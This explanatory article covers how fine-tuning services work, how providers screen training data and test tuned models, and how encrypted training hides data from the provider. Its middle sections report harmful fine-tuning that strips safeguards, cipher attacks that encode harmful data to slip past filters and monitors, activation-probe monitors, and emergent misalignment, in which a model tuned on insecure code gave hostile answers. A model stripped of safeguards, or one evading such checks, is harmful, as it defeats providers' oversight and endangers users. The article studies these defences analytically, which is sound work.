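# Fine-tuning on encrypted data and what a provider can still monitor

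## What does a provider see and check when a customer fine-tunes its model?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model. A developer first trains a large language model on a very large body of text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning continues from that point with a much smaller set of examples. People use it to give a model a house style, teach it a firm's vocabulary, or make it do one narrow task reliably.

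Many companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The provider is the company that runs the training and usually owns or hosts the base model, and the client is the customer who owns the training data. Normally the provider can read everything the client sends, and it uses that access to look for harmful fine-tuning, which removes a model's safeguards or teaches it harmful abilities, on purpose or by accident. Some clients would rather the provider saw none of their data. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed ways to train on data that the server's operator cannot read, but each limits what the provider can check. The ordinary service, where the client hides nothing, is the baseline for judging that loss.

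### From upload to hosted model

The client begins with a file of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, each line holds a prompt and the answer the client wants. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, according to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models and several others through its Azure cloud, on a platform now called Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives the same minimum but recommends hundreds or thousands of examples. For other methods, the client can supply preferred answers for the model to imitate, or an automatic grader that scores the model's attempts.

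The client uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job. For each batch of examples, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in the desired answer. The training software combines the errors into a single number, the loss, and moves each trainable weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. One pass through the file is an epoch. Azure's service saves a working copy of the model after each epoch and keeps the latest three. Training takes minutes to hours.

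The provider then loads the new model onto its servers, and the client sends it prompts over the internet, as with any other hosted model. Microsoft charges for hosting by the hour and deletes a deployment that goes unused for more than 15 days.

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and so is storing a full copy for each client. Microsoft therefore uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA freezes W and adds a second, much narrower path beside it:

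y = Wx + UDx

The matrix D ("down") reduces x to a short list of r numbers, and U ("up") expands that list back to full length. Training changes only U and D and leaves W as it was. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, U and D together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. U starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the base model. The trained matrices from all the layers make up the adapter. Only the change to W has low rank, so Microsoft's description of the method as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one is slightly misleading.

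In an ordinary job of this kind the provider can read five things.

1. **The training examples.** They sit on the provider's storage as plain text.
2. **Activations and gradients.** Activations are the intermediate numbers, such as x and y, that the model computes as it processes an example. Gradients are the directions in which training pushes the weights.
3. **The loss.** Azure also reports the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly, so that five right out of six gives 0.83.
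4. **The trained weights,** here the adapter.
5. **Later prompts and answers,** for as long as the provider hosts the model.

Activations and gradients may look like harmless by-products, but they carry the data. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to y. For a single token, the chain rule gives

gradient for U = g(Dx)ᵀ

gradient for D = (Uᵀg)xᵀ

For a single token, every row of the gradient for D is a multiple of x, the token's activation. Anyone who has that gradient can therefore recover the activation up to scale, except at the first step, when U is zero and so the gradient for D is also zero. Training usually sums gradients over many tokens, which obscures the individual activations but doesn't remove all information about them. A scheme that hid the examples but revealed the gradients would still leak a good deal about the examples.

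The design of the service determines how much of this list a provider has, and designs are changing. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes "Programmed Training", which Microsoft put into public preview in November 2026. The customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors. *Cortex Training*, an announcement from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar service for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The customer's script controls the learning, while Snowflake's servers run the passes through the model and keep the data, the weights and the optimizer's working state, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *Cortex Trainingの概要*. The provider of such a service can still read the examples. But if they arrive batch by batch from a program the customer wrote, the provider may not have the whole dataset before training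 begins.

Providers also differ in where the fine-tuned model runs. The cloud company Crusoe returns the finished weights as a portable file that the client can run anywhere, as Help Net Security reported in *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). If the client runs the model elsewhere, Crusoe doesn't see the later prompts or answers.

### Why providers check

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* gave early evidence in 2023 that fine-tuning is a safety problem. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, undid the model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training, though less.

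Ten examples is also the minimum that OpenAI and Microsoft accept in a fine-tuning file today. Microsoft tells clients that so few examples will not noticeably influence a model's responses. That is sensible advice for teaching a model a new skill, but Qi's result suggests that training a model to stop refusing requests takes much less data.

A 2025 conference paper by many of the same researchers, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, helps explain why. It argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a model starts either to refuse or to comply. A small amount of further training can shift those tokens back. *Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose to the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile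 answers to questions unrelated to code. A provider that reads every training example may therefore still not foresee what the model will do afterwards, because the damage need not resemble the data.

Providers thus have to consider both clients who set out to strip a model's safeguards and clients who mean no harm but end up with a less safe model anyway. Microsoft had the first kind in mind when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning and said it wanted to keep bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious ends. A check on the data is aimed mainly at deliberate misuse, while a test of the finished model can catch both deliberate and accidental loss of safeguards.

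### The checks in use

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two Azure checks, one before training and one after. In the first, Azure automatically scans the customer's file during import for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. Azure then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job.

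After training, a second system holds simulated conversations with the model and scores its answers in the same four categories. Microsoft says it tests its base models the same way. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the client cannot deploy the model and again does not pay for the run.

Customers cannot change the thresholds for either check, even if they have negotiated different content filters for other purposes. To limit the intrusion, Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's other Azure resources. It does not store the training data as part of the evaluation and keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. But its software has to read the data unencrypted to reach that verdict.

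The procedure names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Microsoft's later guide, which covers the GPT-4.1 family and several open-weight models, shows that Microsoft still does at least the test of the finished model. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft releases the partly trained model for deployment only after safety evaluations. Customers can pause jobs only on OpenAI's models, so this is little evidence about the open-weight ones.

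OpenAI's published check comes after training, when it scores the finished model in 13 categories. Several overlap with Azure's, including violence, self-harm (split into intent and instructions), hate, and sexual content, with a separate category for sexual content involving minors. Others go beyond Azure's and cover advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, help with illicit acts, propaganda, and two levels of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the sampled answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the client which categories failed. The client can then change its data and try again. OpenAI also advises clients to run their own tests, since its categories will not cover every use.

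Azure's four categories are about offensive or upsetting content. A model that had learned to give clear instructions for a crime in a neutral tone might therefore do well under all four, but badly under OpenAI's "illicit" category.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, relies on a broader and vaguer power. Its fine-tuning platform, Tinker, lets customers train open-weight models and download the results. The company's *Service Terms of Use*, revised in January 2026, allow it to monitor a customer's use of the service and all of the customer's content, including datasets, prompts and answers, by automated or manual review. The terms make this a right, not an obligation, so customers cannot tell from them whether anyone will look. They set no fixed test that a model must pass. If the company finds a violation, it can remove the content or suspend the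 account.

These three approaches require different kinds of access. For Azure's first check, the provider must be able to read the training examples. For Azure's second check and OpenAI's check, the provider must be able to run the model and read its answers. Monitoring on Tinker can use anything the provider can read until the client downloads the weights and leaves.

### A shrinking closed market and a growing open one

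OpenAI, which has published the longest list of safety categories of the three, is ending its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, October 23, 2026, has already come.

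OpenAI told developers by email that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because its newer models follow instructions so much better that clients can get the same results from a good prompt, faster and more cheaply. The passages of the email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) do not mention safety.

Customers can still fine-tune some closed models. Sawers notes that when OpenAI announced the change, clients could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. Microsoft's guide still lists OpenAI models up to GPT-5 for fine-tuning, with GPT-5 in a private preview. Amazon announced in *AWS simplifies model customization* that it has added reinforcement fine-tuning, starting with its own Nova 2 Lite model.

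Most of the new services, though, are for open-weight models. Crusoe and Snowflake offer such services, and so does Thinking Machines Lab, which released an open-weight model called Inkling and paired it with Tinker, as Brodsky reports in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*. Microsoft also moved partly in this direction in November 2026, when it said it would license the weights of its own models to customers who want to fine-tune them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*.

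Azure and OpenAI both enforce their tests by refusing to deploy a model that fails. A provider that gives the client the weights can't block deployment afterward, so it would have to test the model before releasing them. A client with enough hardware can also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without any provider. Provider checks therefore matter most for closed models, which can be fine-tuned only through the company that holds the weights or a partner it has approved.

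### How well the checks work

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gives figures in its safety documentation for how often the checks miss a harmful job or block a harmless one. Outside researchers have had to test the checks themselves, and their results are mixed.

Attackers have got past providers' checks on fine-tuning data. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025; listed by the UK's AI Security Institute) tested OpenAI's service and showed that checks that judge training examples one at a time have basic limits. Better filters of the same kind would not remove those limits, so providers have reason to want other evidence alongside the examples.

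One such source is the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues studied clients who encode harmful training data so that it looks innocent to human reviewers and content filters. They built a benchmark, CIFR, that scores a defense on whether the model stays safe and whether honest clients still get the fine-tuning they came for. They then trained probes on activations from several fine-tuned models. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, in this case whether the fine-tuning is harmful.

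The probes detected harmful fine-tuning with over 99% accuracy. They also worked on encodings, and whole families of encodings, that the researchers had kept out of the training set. This second result is more encouraging, because a real provider will encounter encodings that its probes weren't trained on. The probes compared well with the best existing monitors.

The 99% accuracy figure comes from one benchmark and one class of concealment, so it does not mean 99% protection. It also doesn't show how many honest clients a provider would accuse, which is what the provider cares about most. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 job in 1,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches 99% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would catch about 10 harmful ones and flag about 100 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false. A provider could accept that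 if a flag led to a closer look, but much less easily if it led to an automatic ban.

A closer look usually means a person or another program reads the client's data. The probe also needs readable activations, which some privacy methods hide along with the examples.

Tests of the finished model cover only a sample of its behavior. A model that answers a few hundred test prompts well may still answer another badly, so the result depends on how well the testers chose their prompts. But because the tests examine the model and not its training data, disguising the data does not by itself defeat them.

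### Why clients want to keep their data private

The most useful datasets for fine-tuning are often the ones a client is least free to share. Hospitals hold patient records, and the US health privacy law HIPAA requires them to sign a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable records on their behalf. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and contract archives contain many other people's secrets. In a case that Microsoft presents as a success story, the legal startup DraftWise fine-tuned OpenAI models on Azure with proprietary legal data to make them better at drafting and reviewing contracts. Other companies have data that would help a competitor.

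The investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to train an open model on private financial data. The model scored 84.7% on tests of financial reasoning and beat leading closed models at a tenth of the cost, according to *Лабораторія Міри Мураті Thinking Machines представила відкриту модель AI*, an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The article adds that large firms in finance and medicine cannot pass confidential data to outside clouds and want full local control. This seems slightly at odds with the Bridgewater example, since Tinker is itself an outside cloud. Presumably only some regulated firms can agree terms with a provider.

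At present, providers mostly give clients promises. Microsoft says that it does not use customer data to train shared models or pass customers' logs or content to the companies that made the models. Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar commitment and treats confidential datasets as confidential information, but its data processing agreement lets it anonymize personal data and use the result for its own purposes. Its standard terms forbid customers to upload health information, financial information or other sensitive categories, so a hospital that accepted those terms could not use the service for its records. An enterprise customer's separate agreement overrides the standard terms where they conflict.

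Promises like these limit what a provider may do with data, but the provider can still read it, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems or serves it with a court order. Some clients want more protection than a contract gives them. In December 2026, Amazon announced that regulated industries can run Claude inside their own data centers, which it advertised as a way to keep sensitive work under the customer's control (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership*, 2026).

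Most cloud services already encrypt data, but ordinary encryption covers only two of the three states data can be in.

Encryption in storage protects data on disk, so a thief who steals the disk gets only ciphertext, the encrypted form. Encryption in transit prevents anyone along the network route from reading the data. In both cases, the server must turn the ciphertext back into plaintext, the readable form, before it can work on the data. A training job multiplies the client's data by the model's weights, and a normal processor can do this only with the unencrypted numbers. Once the server has decrypted the data, the provider can read it, however strong the disk encryption is.

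Encryption in use, as the industry loosely calls it, would close this last gap by letting a server compute on data that its operator cannot read. There are three main approaches. With fully homomorphic encryption, a server computes directly on ciphertexts and gets an encrypted result. With secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly compute a result without seeing each other's inputs. With a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a chip decrypts the data internally, where the machine's operator cannot read it.

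People often mention differential privacy alongside these methods, but it solves a different problem. A trained model can memorize parts of its training data, and someone who questions it cleverly enough may extract a name or a diagnosis. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single record. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. In its standard form, take any two datasets A and B that differ in one record. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

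Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(B) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of getting any particular model. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise that probability by about 10%, and at ε = 3, by a factor of about 20. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

The usual way to train with differential privacy is to cap the size of each example's gradient, then add random noise to the sum before updating the weights. Whoever runs the training has to compute each exact gradient before capping it, so a provider that does this for a client sees every record in full. In a less common variant, the client adds noise to the data before uploading it, which obscures what the provider sees but greatly reduces quality. Differential privacy protects the people in the dataset from those who later use the model, whereas encryption in use protects the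 dataset from the provider but doesn't prevent memorization. A hospital that trained on encrypted records could therefore still end up with a model that reproduces them.

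## How can a server train on data it cannot read?

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the client has the key to decrypt the result. Training a neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle a server can fine-tune a model this way without learning anything about the examples. To make this work in practice, researchers have had to change either the model or how the client and server divide the work.

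The idea is almost as old as public-key encryption. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, observed that a system holding encrypted data could do little more than store it and return it. They thought this limit came from the encryption functions then in use, and that better ones probably existed. RSA, which Rivest and Adleman had just invented with Adi Shamir, already allowed multiplication. In its basic form it raises a message m to a fixed power k, and since m₁ᵏ × m₂ᵏ = (m₁m₂)ᵏ, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product. But nobody knew how to get an encryption of the sum from RSA ciphertexts. The 1978 paper proposed four schemes that could add, but Brickell and Yacobi later broke all four in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, two using only ciphertexts and two using some known messages as well.

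A secure scheme that could both add and multiply without limit took another three decades. Craig Gentry, a student of the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, found one in 2009. His scheme was far too slow for machine learning, but faster ones followed. Much of the work on encrypted training now uses CKKS, which Jung Hee Cheon and three colleagues published in 2017. CKKS computes on approximate real numbers, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small rounding errors.

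### A small example

Modern schemes of this kind encrypt a message m with a formula like this one:

b = a·s + e + Δm (mod q)

Here s is the client's secret key, a is a fresh random number, and e is a small random error. The scaling factor Δ lifts the message m well above the error. "Mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the client computes b − a·s, which leaves Δm + e, then divides by Δ and rounds.

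Take q = 1000, Δ = 100 and s = 7. To encrypt 3, the client draws a = 123 and e = 2, and gets b = 861 + 2 + 300 = 1163, which is 163 mod 1000. To encrypt 4, it draws a = 45 and e = −1, and gets b = 315 − 1 + 400 = 714. The server receives (123, 163) and (45, 714).

Suppose the model has two readable weights, 2 and −1, so that the server needs 2 × 3 − 1 × 4. It applies the weights directly to the ciphertexts:

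2·(123, 163) − (45, 714) = (201, −388) = (201, 612) mod 1000

The client decrypts this by computing 612 − 201 × 7 = −795, which is 205 mod 1000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 2, the right answer. The server never used s and never had the 3, the 4 or the 2 in unencrypted form.

This works because the formula is linear, so a weighted sum of ciphertexts is a ciphertext of the weighted sum. A layer's main calculation, Wx, consists of many weighted sums.

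The error e protects s by making each ciphertext only a noisy equation about s. Without e, anyone who knew the message behind one ciphertext could usually solve for s. The toy version is still insecure, because an attacker can try all 1,000 keys. In a real system, s, a and e are polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, and security depends on the assumption that recovering s from these noisy equations is infeasible.

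CKKS does not round at the end, so the answer above would come out as 2.05, with the extra 0.05 treated as one more rounding error. Its long polynomials also let one ciphertext carry many numbers, each in its own slot. With the settings researchers have used for fine-tuning, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, and one operation acts on all of them at once. But the server can only combine numbers in matching slots. To add two numbers in different slots, it must first rotate one of the ciphertexts, which is slow.

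### Noise, levels and bootstrapping

The answer in the example had an error of 5, larger than either of the original errors. Every operation adds to the error, and multiplying by large weights adds a lot. A weight of 30 would turn an error of 2 into 60. The toy scheme tolerates errors only up to about 50, so the client would round to the wrong number.

Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder than multiplying one by a known weight. The ciphertexts for 3 and 4 hide the values 302 and 399, whose product is 120,498, or 12 × 100² plus an error of 498. The scale has grown from 100 to 100². The pair (a, b) also becomes three numbers, because the product of b₁ − a₁s and b₂ − a₂s contains an s² term. The client gives the server an extra public key to reduce the three numbers back to two, a step called relinearization.

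The server then divides by 100 to restore the scale. That leaves about 1,205, which represents 12 with a small error. But the division also shrinks the modulus q by a factor of 100. Starting from q = 10,000,000, one multiplication leaves 100,000 and a second leaves 1,000, which is too small to hold another product. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it still has room for. Real weights are fractions such as 0.37, which the server must also scale up to whole numbers, so in CKKS even multiplying by a weight the server can read uses a level.

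A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needs many more multiplications in a row than any practical modulus allows. Gentry's solution was bootstrapping. Decryption is itself a calculation on a, b and s, so the client gives the server an encrypted copy of s. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the server treats its a and b as ordinary known numbers and carries out the decryption formula with the encrypted s. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message with its levels restored. The server has run the decryption procedure, but entirely on encrypted values, so it has learned nothing. (This does require the extra assumption that an encryption of the key under itself is safe to hand out.)

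CKKS can compute only sums and products, which makes taking a remainder mod q difficult. Its bootstrapping approximates the remainder with a sine wave, which repeats at regular intervals as remainders do. By refreshing ciphertexts periodically, a server can continue a calculation indefinitely. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) credits this step with making the encryption "fully" homomorphic.

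Bootstrapping is by far the slowest operation. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it takes over 100 times as long as multiplying two ciphertexts. The paper's system has 12 levels after bootstrapping and needs 3 of them to bootstrap again, so it can do 9 multiplications in between.

Alternatively, when a ciphertext runs out of levels, the client can decrypt it, encrypt the value again and send it back with all its levels restored. Whether to use bootstrapping or the client's help is the main choice in designing encrypted training. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026) describes an early design in which the client restored the ciphertexts between updates, and a later system, ReBoot, which trained networks using bootstrapping, without the client's help. For language models, the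 choice also determines who ends up with the adapter and which models a provider can safely offer.

### A training step with the client's help

The French cryptography company Zama offers an interactive design in its open library Concrete ML. Zama's *Encrypted fine-tuning* describes how the server runs the computationally heavy linear layers, while the client handles the adapter, the loss and the weight updates. As before, a layer with an adapter computes y = Wx + UDx, with W frozen. [x] denotes x in encrypted form. One training step goes like this.

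1. The client turns its text into vectors. For the first outsourced layer, it encrypts the input x and sends [x] to the server.
2. The server multiplies by its readable W, just as in the small example, and returns [Wx].
3. The client decrypts Wx, computes UDx on its own machine and adds the two. It then applies whatever non-linear functions come next, which gives the input for the following layer. Client and server repeat the exchange for each outsourced layer.
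4. After the last layer, the client compares the model's output with the answer it wanted and computes the loss.
5. The gradients travel back through the model the same way. If g is the gradient with respect to y, the client needs Wᵀg + Dᵀ(Uᵀg) to continue to the layer below. It sends [g], the server returns [Wᵀg], and the client adds the rest.
6. The client computes the gradients for U and D and updates them.

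The server multiplies each ciphertext by known weights, never by another ciphertext, and does so only once before the client decrypts the result. It therefore needs no bootstrapping. The client then uses the decrypted numbers to compute, without approximation, the functions that are difficult to compute under encryption.

The server does much more of the work than the client. In the earlier example, the client's adapter needs less than 1% as many multiplications per token as the server's 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W. Zama says that for large models more than 99% of the weights can stay on the server. It recommends spreading the server's work over several machines for models the size of GPT-2 (released in 2019) or larger.

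The client has to stay connected throughout training and encrypt and decrypt everything it exchanges with the server. Every layer requires a round trip in each direction.

In this design the provider never holds the adapter, even in encrypted form. U and D stay unencrypted on the client's machine, and the client can switch them off to compare the tuned model with the original. To use the tuned model after training, the client can keep sending encrypted vectors to the server and adding UDx itself.

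### Why the interactive design suits only open-weight models

At every layer the client learns both x and Wx, and with enough such pairs it can work out W.

The simplest way for a client to recover W is to send inputs that are 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is in the first position of x, Wx is the first column of W. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on, so a matrix with 4,096 columns takes 4,096 queries. The server can't refuse these inputs, because they arrive encrypted and look like any others.

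The client doesn't even need special inputs. Put n input vectors side by side in a matrix X and the server's n answers in a matrix Y, so that Y = WX. If W has n columns and the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, then

W = YX⁻¹

Every token in an ordinary training job supplies one such pair at each layer. With 128 tokens per example, 32 examples give 4,096 pairs. Real activations may be close to linear combinations of one another, and encryption adds small errors, so a client might need many more pairs and a least-squares fit, but most fine-tuning jobs would supply enough pairs anyway. To stop clients from collecting enough, a provider would have to cut them off after a few dozen short examples.

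Adding noise to the answers would not help much either, because noise small enough to leave the training intact is also small enough to average out over many queries. The remedy is to stop giving the client each layer's output, which requires the server to compute the non-linear functions itself.

The interactive design assumes that the weights are already public, in which case none of this matters. The client needs the server only for computing power and memory. A client with enough hardware could download the same model and train it without encryption. If the model were closed, this protocol would effectively give the client its weights.

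### A training step without the client's help

Rho's team, from Seoul National University, the encryption company CryptoLab and UCLA, built a system in which the client uploads encrypted data and the server does everything else. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same general approach but reworks the encrypted arithmetic, which makes it about eight times faster on the same hardware. Both systems fine-tune a two-layer model in the style of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to classify text rather than write it.

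The client generates its keys, keeps the secret key and gives the server the public ones needed for relinearization, rotation and bootstrapping. It then converts each token into its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and encrypts the embeddings. FELID assumes that the client has the embedding table and does the conversion locally. This is a sensible choice because looking up a row whose number is secret would take the server a lot of computation, but a provider with a closed model would have to give clients its embedding table.

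From there the server works alone. It multiplies the encrypted embeddings by the frozen weights, which it can read, and by the adapter, which it can no longer read after the first update. It computes the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, then the classification, and then the loss. It begins the backward pass by subtracting the correct label from the predicted probabilities, and the result is also encrypted. It then works back through the layers to compute encrypted gradients, which it averages over the batch.

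The server then updates the trainable weights with a version of AdamW, a standard optimizer. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, m̂ and v̂, and moves the weight by an amount proportional to

m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Rho and colleagues changed the denominator to √(v̂ + ε), so that the server needs one approximation, of 1/√x, in place of separate ones for the square root and the division. They also had to make ε larger than usual, because 1/√x is very hard to approximate close to zero. FELID uses the same version.

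FELID packs the adapter matrices from both layers into a single ciphertext for this update. The main matrix of the model's final classifier takes nine more. A training step on a batch of 16 examples needs 919 bootstrapping operations, compared with 2,300 for the earlier method.

Many of FELID's savings come from how it arranges numbers in the ciphertexts. Rho's system lays out each example row by row, so the server must repeatedly rotate ciphertexts, a slow operation, to align the numbers. FELID packs matching entries from all the examples in a batch next to each other and processes the matrices column by column. For the main multiplications by frozen weights in one attention layer, this reduces the rotations for a batch of 16 from 102,480 to 480. In another part of the attention calculation, FELID uses slightly more rotations (23,448 against 20,160) in exchange for using 3 levels instead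 of 7.

The server computes the loss at every step but has it only as a ciphertext, so it cannot tell whether the model has stopped improving or something has gone wrong. It also can't use the loss to adjust settings, as an engineer normally would. In Rho's experiments, the best ε differed from task to task, so a real provider would have to guess it or rely on the client to try out settings and decrypt the results.

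When training ends, the adapter stays on the server, encrypted under the client's key so that the provider can't read it. In Rho's version, the client never receives the adapter. To use the model, the client sends encrypted prompts. The server runs them through the base model and the encrypted adapter and returns encrypted predictions.

### Replacing softmax

The server can only add and multiply, so it can compute only polynomials. It must replace every other function with a polynomial that approximates it closely enough over the range of values that occur. In a transformer, the hardest function to replace is softmax, which determines how strongly each token attends to every other token.

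For token i, the model computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each token j a key vector kⱼ. The weight that token i gives to token j is

exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens. This requires an exponential and a division. To stop the exponentials from becoming enormous, software also subtracts the largest score first, and finding the largest of several hidden numbers means comparing them, which isn't a polynomial operation either.

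Rho and colleagues replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, a function that depends on the distance between the query and the key:

exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / (2√d))

The only division is by a constant that the server knows in advance. The input to the exponential is never positive, so the result always lies between 0 and 1 and the server doesn't need to find a maximum.

The kernel is closely related to softmax. Since ‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k, it equals softmax's numerator, exp(q·k/√d), multiplied by two factors that shrink as the vectors get longer. Unlike softmax, it doesn't guarantee that each token's attention weights add up to 1.

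The exponential itself still needs a polynomial. Rho's team used

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

which the server computes by squaring k times. With k = 10 and x = −1, it gives 0.3677, against a true value of 0.3679. But ten squarings use ten levels, more than the nine available between refreshes. The approximation also works only within a limited range. Below x = −2,048, the number in the brackets is less than −1, and squaring it ten times soon produces something astronomically large. The server gets no error message when this happens, because it can't see the values.

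FELID also tries the Epanechnikov kernel, which drops in proportion to the squared distance between query and key and is exactly zero beyond a certain distance. The sharp corner where it reaches zero is hard to approximate with a polynomial. FELID avoids much of this difficulty by combining the kernel with bootstrapping, which refreshes the ciphertext. Bootstrapping already computes sines and cosines, and the server can choose the last polynomial in that computation so that the same operation also applies the kernel, with almost no extra computation.

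FELID still approximates softmax once, at the end, to turn the classifier's scores into probabilities. It also keeps layer normalization, which rescales the numbers between parts of the model. Normalization typically needs about 20 levels, so FELID adds two extra refreshes in the middle of it.

A provider therefore can't simply encrypt the model it already sells. For FELID, Zhang and colleagues took a trained BERT model, replaced its attention with a kernel, and trained the affected weights further so that the new model imitated the old one. They could do this without encryption because it involved no client data, and it took under an hour for a two-layer model. A modern model with hundreds of billions of weights would presumably take much longer.

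### Why adapters keep the cost down

Adapters mainly save memory in ordinary fine-tuning, but under encryption they have the advantage of keeping most of the model readable to the server.

If the server retrained all of W, the update ΔW would depend on the client's data and would therefore have to be encrypted. After one step, the full matrix W + ΔW would be encrypted too, so every later multiplication by it would involve two ciphertexts. Rho and colleagues measured this as 4.6 times slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a readable matrix of the same size.

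With an adapter, W never changes, so the server can keep it unencrypted. Only the thin matrices U and D are encrypted. The server computes Dx first and then multiplies the short result by U, so it doesn't need to compute the full product UD. In Rho's model, the vectors have 768 numbers and the adapter reduces them to 2, so multiplying by each encrypted matrix takes 384 times less work than multiplying by a full encrypted one.

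Adapters save even more work in the optimizer, which must compute an inverse square root for each trainable weight. Because the inputs span a wide range, this usually requires a bootstrapping operation for each ciphertext of weights. Full fine-tuning of the two-layer model would fill 368 of these ciphertexts, while adapters fill only 15.

### How accurate is the result?

Zhang and colleagues tested FELID on three tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests from 2018. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases; in RTE, whether one follows from the other; and in STS-B, how similar they are. The scores below are F1 (combining precision and recall) for MRPC, accuracy for RTE, and correlation with human ratings for STS-B. A perfect score is 1 for all three. The first column of results is for ordinary full fine-tuning with softmax, and the others are for adapters, with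 and without encryption.

| Task | Full, softmax, unencrypted | Gaussian, unencrypted | Gaussian, encrypted | Epanechnikov, unencrypted | Epanechnikov, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.826 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| RTE | 0.588 | 0.603 | 0.596 | 0.607 | 0.592 |
| STS-B | 0.842 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.782 |
| Average | 0.754 | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.755 | 0.736 |

With the Gaussian kernel, encryption lowers scores by about half a percentage point on average. With the Epanechnikov kernel, it lowers them by about two points, mostly because of a 4.5-point drop on STS-B. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which seems fair for the Gaussian kernel but generous for the Epanechnikov kernel.

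We can learn very little from the RTE scores. The usual test set has only 277 sentence pairs, so the drop from 0.603 to 0.596 is a difference of two pairs. A model that always gave the more common answer would score about 0.53, so none of these models had learned the task well.

The earlier results from Rho and colleagues, which cover six tasks, are less favorable. The average score fell from 0.707 with ordinary full fine-tuning to 0.662 with encrypted adapters. The Gaussian kernel doesn't seem to have caused the drop, since full fine-tuning with it scored 0.710, slightly better than with softmax. Switching to adapters without encryption lowered the average to 0.677, and encryption accounted for the remaining 0.015. Even that 0.015 may overstate the effect of encryption, because the unencrypted scores were the best of ten runs.

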